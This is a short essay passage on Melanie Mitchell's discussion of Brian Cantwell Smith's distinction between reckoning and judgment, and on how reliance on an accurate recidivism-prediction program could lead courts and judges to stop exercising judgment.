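Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes Smith's claim that no approach to AI had "even begun to wrestle with the question" of how to build judgment. Mitchell thinks this is still true. She seems to me too harsh on the attempts, since Anthropic does wrestle with the question in its constitution. But none of the designs has yet produced a system that clearly has judgment in Smith's sense, so I don't think she is too harsh on the results.

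His fear that we will use reckoning systems where we need judgment applies even to machines that do their work well. People will be more tempted to rely on a program that is usually right about which prisoners will reoffend than on one that is often wrong, and the better its record, the less carefully they will look at a prisoner who doesn't fit the usual pattern.

Smith also feared that if we were too impressed by reckoning, we would come to expect it of people. A court might keep its human judges but start to assess them by how often they agree with the program. A judge who departed from the program's score because she had listened to the prisoner would then seem to have made an error. People would still make every decision, but the judges would have good reason to stop using their judgment.
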